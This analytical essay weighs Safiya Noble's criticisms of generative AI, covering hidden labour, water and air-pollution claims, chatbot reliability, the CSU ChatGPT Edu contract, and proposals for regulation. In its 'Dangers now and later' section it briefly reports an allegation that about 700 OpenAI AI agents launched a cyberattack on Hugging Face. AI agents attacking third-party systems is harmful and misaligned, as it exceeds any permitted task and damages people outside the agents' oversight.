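Noble talks about Kenyan "data cleaners" who look at horrific material so that a model can be trained. This closely matches what Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023. OpenAI had hired an outsourcing firm called Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to recognise such text and keep it out of training data and ChatGPT's answers. Workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Several told Perrigo that the work had scarred them. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, months before ChatGPT's public release.

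The clearest medical evidence comes from people who did similar work. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama. All of them were suing, so they weren't a random sample, and watching violent videos for Facebook may do more damage than reading violent text for OpenAI. Still, reading the text probably does some harm.

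Since the 2023 reporting, data workers in Kenya have formed their own association, and in September 2024 the country's Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta there even though a contractor had employed them. Job security seems to have changed less. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), which used European data-protection law to investigate the industry, describes contracts that leave workers unsure of renewal and let employers change their conditions. It also criticises Kenya's government for encouraging outsourcing in ways that favour AI companies over workers. The researchers argue that the secrecy is deliberate, because companies face no technical obstacle to giving people contracts that set out their tasks and pay. This is the best support for Noble's claim that the labour is deliberately hidden.

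She extends the point to mining. She mentioned coltan miners to Wakelee-Lynch, and she discussed mineral extraction in Congo and Australia at a panel described in the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*. Coltan contains tantalum, which manufacturers use in small electronic components. In late 2024, United Nations experts estimated that the M23 armed group was collecting at least $800,000 a month by taxing the coltan trade around Rubaya, in eastern Congo.

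The abuse in the mines is real, but the minerals also go into phones, laptops, cars and nearly everything else with a circuit board. Sarah Senk made this point after interviewing Noble, saying none of it was new with AI. To know how much generative AI adds, somebody would have to trace the minerals in data-centre hardware back to particular mines.

In her Los Angeles example, Noble complains instead that AI is replacing people. She listed restaurants and caterers going out of business, and costumers, actors, writers and directors losing out as AI arrived. These people's work isn't hidden inside a chatbot, apart from writing and performances that ended up in training data. Her claim needs evidence that jobs have gone and that AI is the reason.

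The first part is easy to show. FilmLA, which handles filming permits, counted 23,480 days of location shooting in the region in 2024, fewer than in any year on record except 2020. The second part is much harder to show, because other things could explain the decline. Writers and actors were on strike for months in 2023, studios had cut back after the streaming boom, and productions were leaving for places with better tax incentives. A caterer loses the same money whether a film moves to London or a studio generates it on a computer, and in 2024 the move was far more likely.

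Hollywood's workers also had power that the Kenyan labellers lacked. They could shut down their industry for five months, which a worker in Nairobi on a short contract, two companies removed from OpenAI, can't do. The contracts that ended the 2023 strikes restrict how studios may use AI and require, for instance, that studios tell writers when material they give them was AI-generated.

### Eight glasses of water

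In late 2025, Noble said on the podcast My Robot Teacher that, according to the last study she had seen, one prompt was equivalent to pouring eight glasses of water on the ground. She didn't name the study. Taiyo Inoue, who co-hosts the show with Senk, objected that estimates of the environmental impact varied wildly and that he was unsure of the truth.

They do vary, but nowhere near enough to rescue her figure. Eight glasses of 240 ml come to 1,920 ml.

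In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.26 ml of water, about five drops, and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. Noble's figure is about 7,400 times larger. Google had reasons to want a low number, and its method helped produce one. It counted the water that cools its data centres but left out the water power stations use to generate the electricity, the training of the model, and requests for images or video. A median also gives little indication of how much the longest and most computationally demanding prompts use.

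For an ordinary prompt, the biggest of these omissions is the water used to generate electricity. American power stations consume very roughly 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, so 0.24 watt-hours would add about 0.7 ml. That brings the total to about 1 ml, and Noble's figure is still nearly 2,000 times too high.

Researchers led by Shaolei Ren at the University of California, Riverside, published a far higher estimate in 2023. They calculated that GPT-3 used about 500 ml of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on where and when it ran. Their figure included the water used by power stations to generate the electricity.

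| Estimate | Water per prompt or response | Noble's figure is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.26 ml | about 7,400 times |
| The same, with rough power-station water | about 1 ml | about 1,900 times |
| Ren's group, GPT-3 | 10–50 ml | 38–192 times |
| Noble | 1,920 ml | |

In 2024, *The Washington Post* and Ren's group estimated that GPT-4 uses 519 ml of water to write a 100-word email. Even this, the highest widely cited estimate, is little more than two glasses.

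She could have done a quick calculation to see that 1,920 ml per prompt was implausible. In July 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 1,920 ml each, those prompts would use 4.8 billion litres a day, more than New York City's daily water supply.

Her joke to Wakelee-Lynch about students deciding "whether to burn down a tree" to find a restaurant has the same problem, though presumably nobody took it literally. Her underlying question, whether a given use of AI is worth the resources it consumes, is a good one. But a student who believes the eight-glasses figure will answer it wrongly for nearly every text prompt, and may not think to ask the question about generating video, which needs far more electricity.

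### Memphis

A data centre can make the air worse for people who live next to it even if the average prompt uses very few resources, so Noble's example of Memphis is much better than her example of the glasses.

Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in South Memphis in 2024, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of heavy industry. The grid couldn't immediately supply all the power xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site in spring 2025 and counted 35 turbines. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Residents' best information about what was running near their homes came from aerial photographs, so "hidden" is a fairly accurate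 description here.

In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions, and campaigners appealed. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule clarifying that turbines like these need permits even if they are portable. By then xAI was using more turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, and the dispute had shifted to those turbines.

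The health evidence is weaker than the legal case. *Time* reported in August 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, had found a 79% rise in peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the site since the turbines arrived. Average levels rose by only about 3%. The city commissioned air tests that June and said they found no dangerous levels of any pollutant measured, but the tests covered only two days and did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

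Noble said residents were asking why their asthma was getting worse. Neither set of measurements can show whether it was. The Memphis area had high rates of childhood asthma before xAI came, and separating the effect of the turbines from that of the refinery, the steelworks and the traffic would take years of medical records. But nitrogen dioxide is a known trigger for asthma, and a regulator doesn't normally wait to find out how many people are ill before asking a company to apply for a permit.

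Senk said afterwards that there was no reason for the Memphis site to pollute as much as it did, and she seems to be right. Pollution controls are standard equipment for gas turbines, and xAI's permit for the 15 turbines required them.

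## Is generative AI oversold, and what would she do about it?

Whether those harms are justified depends on what people get in return, and Noble thinks they get very little. She argues that chatbots make too many mistakes, can't create anything new, and benefit only a small group of people. The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

### How often are chatbots wrong?

By 2024, Noble was already saying that companies had released these products too early. In late 2025, she told Wakelee-Lynch that according to the latest research, large language models were "a little bit more than 50 percent reliable". She didn't name the research, but it may well have been *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published that October. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant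 problem in 45% of them and none in the other 55%.

If this is her source, she overstated its findings. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. News is also a hard subject for a program whose training ended months earlier.

No single percentage can describe generative AI's reliability, because error rates depend on the task. When Xu and colleagues checked claims in Google's AI Overviews against the cited pages, about 11% failed. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 15% of the tasks on a coding test Amazon ran for a launch that month.

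The rate also depends on whether a model declines to answer when it is uncertain. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two OpenAI models on the same hard factual questions. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. The newer model scores slightly worse if only correct answers count, but most users should prefer it.

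Noble's claim about businesses is much weaker. On My Robot Teacher in 2025, she cited a recent study, again without naming it, in which companies were rejecting language models because they needed 30% more staff to check the mistakes. Two reports from the second half of that year partly fit her description. MIT's Project NANDA said that 95% of the organisations it studied had seen no return from generative AI. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 American office workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves a colleague to fix it. They estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, which is under 4% of pay for somebody earning $5,000 a month.

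Neither report says that companies enlarged their workforces by 30%, and the job figures make it very hard to believe that many did. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. Checking a chatbot's work does cost money, and a company that ignores this cost will overestimate its savings. But Noble used the study to ask why anyone would sell schools a product that big companies had rejected, and she hasn't shown that they rejected it.

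### Can a model produce anything new?

At the end of the podcast, Noble said that a language model "can only be trained on what has already happened". She contrasted this with human creativity, which she called our superpower, and said she didn't believe models would ever match it.

The first part is true, but the second doesn't follow from it. A child who has practised long division on a few hundred examples can divide two twenty-digit numbers that nobody has divided before, because the child has learned a method. Language models also learn methods, though less dependably. Developers then train them on problems with checkable answers. The model tries many solutions, and an automatic procedure makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Some of those solutions may never have appeared in any human text.

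A model that is nearly always wrong can still discover something if its answers can be checked reliably and with little computation. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 10,000, and a program rejects every invalid one. After 50,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The true chance would be lower because real attempts aren't independent: a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

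In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only rearrange the past.

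Noble could answer that people posed these problems, and that most creative work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can certify that a novel is good. She also seems to use "creativity" more broadly, to include people's capacity to change. But most people consider mathematics creative work, so "never" was too strong.

She made a better argument about the past when she told Wakelee-Lynch that data systems judge people by their records and can decide when a child is five whether that child is capable of going to college. A model's ability to prove theorems doesn't help that child. A school that treats the prediction as a limit and stops teaching the child difficult material can make it come true.

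### Who gains from it?

On a 2026 panel reported by the Clayman Institute, Noble conceded that AI is particularly helpful for coding, but asked of everything else, "What is the point of any of it?" She also said that people who code, most of them men, have an inflated view of AI's usefulness.

She may well be right about the programmers. They can run a program and see whether it works, so they get more from an unreliable assistant than a social worker or a historian would. Because they spend all day on the task that suits the tool best, they are likely to overestimate how useful it is for other work.

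On My Robot Teacher, co-host Taiyo Inoue gave Noble the strongest counterexample he could think of, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It has predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Noble granted that there might be some good applications, but asked how they would "map then to healthcare for everyone". She compared such projects to the Manhattan Project, where scientists did remarkable work without taking responsibility for what followed.

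It is odd to expect a protein database to provide healthcare for everyone. The discoverers of insulin sold their patent for a dollar each, and a century later some Americans were rationing the drug because of its price. The discovery was still a huge benefit, and the price was a failure of politics. Noble has a stronger point about public money. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that scientists, many of them publicly funded, had spent decades working out, so the public had a claim to some return. It got one when DeepMind put the predictions online for free. But AlphaFold is a specialised scientific tool, so its value doesn't show whether ChatGPT is worth having.

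For the economy as a whole, the evidence so far is closer to Noble's view than to the industry's. Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. This is mostly the effect of spending on AI, which would raise GDP even if nobody found the finished data centres useful. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". The Burning Glass report finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and suggests AI as one possible cause.

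GDP misses some benefits, though. When a tenant uses a free chatbot to explain an eviction notice, GDP barely changes. Noble says evidence that the technology is making people better off is "hard to come by", but she looks mainly at wages, hiring and public services, where this kind of help wouldn't show up.

### ChatGPT at Cal State

Noble told the podcast that chatbots "were built for Fortune 500 companies" and that education was now being offered the leftovers. That doesn't match the history of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released free to the public in November 2022, nine months before it started selling a business version. But companies do market chatbots to education, and the biggest sale was to California State University (CSU), a system Noble loves and where she earned degrees from Fresno State and San José State.

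In February 2025, CSU announced that it would give everyone ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities. Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney, two professors at San Francisco State, write in AAUP's *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education* that almost nobody on the faculty knew it was coming, and that the partnership was described in an internal slide deck as a "huge branding opp". The first contract cost $16.9 million for eighteen months. In May 2026, CSU renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, to cover more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff (Local News Matters, 2026).

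That comes to about $24 a year per person. Roughly 47% of staff and students have activated their accounts, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026), so the price is about $52 per activated account. This is cheap compared with the $144 a year listed in UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*, even after a 40% price cut there. CSU says OpenAI was the least costly option and that campuses and individuals had been paying for their own accounts, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*. But Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) describes the first contract as "no-bid", so outsiders can't easily check whether a competitor would have charged less.

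Opponents compare the price with what else CSU could buy. The system faces $144 million in cuts, and San Francisco State has proposed laying off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track professors. If a teaching post costs $130,000 a year with benefits, $13 million would pay for 100. *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 CSU students, faculty and alumni had signed a petition against renewal by March 2026. The faculty union filed a charge over CSU's refusal to negotiate about the initiative, and the state's labour board issued a complaint against the university in January 2026. The dispute continued after the renewal, and *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reported a protest at San Diego State in October.

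The case for the contract is mostly about fairness and privacy. In a 2025 survey, 84% of CSU students who responded said they used ChatGPT. Without a shared subscription, the better-off ones would pay for the full version and the rest would use the free one. Nik Janos and Zach Justus, professors at Chico State, add that ChatGPT Edu protects university data better. Inoue, who also supports the agreement, told EdSource that worries about false answers and mental health are reasons for faculty to take part. In EdSource's *Cal State goes all in on AI* (2026), CSU argues that AI will transform work and that students should learn to use it before they graduate.

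None of this shows that students learn more with a chatbot. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students either ordinary GPT-4, a version that gave hints designed with teachers, or no AI at all. Students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher on practice problems than students with no AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. The version with hints largely prevented that drop. These were teenagers using a 2023 model, so the result may not carry over to Fresno State. But it makes the faculty's complaint that ChatGPT Edu is "not designed, trained, or optimized for education" look more serious than the complaint about its price.

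In November 2026, Noble's own employer, the University of California, also signed a one-year, $1.2 million agreement with OpenAI, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The university says the deal will make access more equal and that professors can still decide whether to use AI in their courses. Its Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, learned of the final decision an hour before the public did.

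### Dangers now and later

Three days before that announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleged that the company had failed to secure its models, after about 700 of its AI agents launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Noble tends to talk about more familiar dangers. She told Wakelee-Lynch that chatbots flatter people, encourage children and vulnerable users to harm themselves, and weaken social relationships. She says much less about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it.

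Some critics who share many of her concerns reject that possibility outright. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), calls such claims overblown and says companies use talk of superintelligence to win the right to regulate themselves. But companies can exploit a fear whether or not it is justified. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a debate among many factions rather than two sides.

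Governments can also regulate both kinds of danger. Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and the other requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Legislators have limited time, so the two kinds of danger compete for their attention, but the same inspectors and reporting rules could often cover both. If Bonta's allegations are right, the Hugging Face attack was a present harm of the kind that people worried about future AI had predicted.

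### What she wants done

Noble's most important proposal is to test products before release. In the 2023 NPR interview that WYSO republished, she called for "a robust human and civil rights framework" and said companies shouldn't be free to sell harmful products and recall them later. For this to work, a regulator would have to decide what to test, how large a gap between groups counts as a failure, and when to block a release. That is manageable for software that screens job applicants but much harder for a general chatbot, because people use it for thousands of purposes and its biases can change with the wording of a request. Regulators would probably have to test particular uses and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

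New York City already has a narrow version. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get independent bias audits of their automated hiring tools and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, but without one the law is nearly useless to a rejected applicant.

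In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law, against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, and then postponed its start until June 2026. According to the Clayman Institute, Genevieve Smith, who moderated Noble's 2026 panel, told the audience that xAI then sued, claiming the rules would force its chatbot Grok to promote the state's ideological views. Smith said the US Department of Justice joined the suit and legislators substantially weakened the law. Noble's framework would face the same opposition, backed by more money.

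In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to her rule. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The bill is not law, and Noble would presumably want discrimination to count among the dangers that could block a release.

She also rejects the idea that everyone must adopt AI. She asks her students whether they need it for a given task and whether they could do the task without it. An institution could turn that into a rule. CSU's faculty union is bargaining for the right to opt out of new classroom technology and for a guarantee that AI won't replace its members. Such a contract seems more achievable than a national limit on adoption, because only two parties have to agree to it.

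Noble has also compared the technology companies to the tobacco industry. American tobacco control took decades of medical evidence, internal documents that lawsuits exposed, and a 1998 settlement in which the big manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion and restrict their advertising. Suits like Bonta's could play a similar role for AI. But cigarettes cause cancer when used as intended, and researchers could measure it. A chatbot may harm one user and help another, so there is a weaker case for making everyone use it less. The precedent fits best where the harm is specific, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide.

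Noble had already urged technology companies, in *Algorithms of Oppression*, to employ people with graduate degrees in ethnic studies, gender studies, the social sciences and the humanities. She tells her computer science students that "you have no business designing technology for society" if you know nothing about society. People with that training might well have spotted the missing Black doctors or the pornography sooner, but they would also need the power to stop a release. Google hired Gebru to co-lead a team on AI ethics, and she lost her job there in 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said it had fired her.

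Public-interest technology, built mainly for public benefit rather than profit, would avoid that conflict. Noble told My Robot Teacher that every campus should have a centre for it. In a survey she worked on with the UCLA law school, undergraduates were keen on careers in the field but couldn't find courses that led to them, and didn't want to earn a tenth of what Meta pays. Her plan therefore needs degrees, jobs and long-term funding for both.

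Some of this is starting to happen, although for more practical reasons than hers. CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the state's community colleges and the University of California are discussing more AI alternatives of their own to save money and protect data. Switzerland went further in 2025, when two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model whose training data outsiders can inspect. Its larger version is still far smaller than the leading commercial models. That would suit Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT, who argued on Noble's panel that many tasks may not need such enormous systems. It also fits Noble's old preference for narrow, curated search engines. But small models usually store less information and make more mistakes, and unreliability was one of her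 main complaints.

Finally, Noble expects workers to demand that their pension funds stop investing in surveillance and anti-democratic technologies. She told Wakelee-Lynch that pensions are "propping up" venture capital's speculative bets. A fund that has promised money to a venture capital firm usually can't withdraw it for about ten years, so members could mostly hope to stop the next commitment. Selling shares is quicker, but a handful of technology companies made up roughly a third of the S&P 500's value in 2025, and a fund that dropped them would take a large risk with its members' retirement savings. Selling probably wouldn't hurt the companies much either. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) estimated that divestment on the present scale barely changes a company's cost of raising money, because other investors buy the shares.
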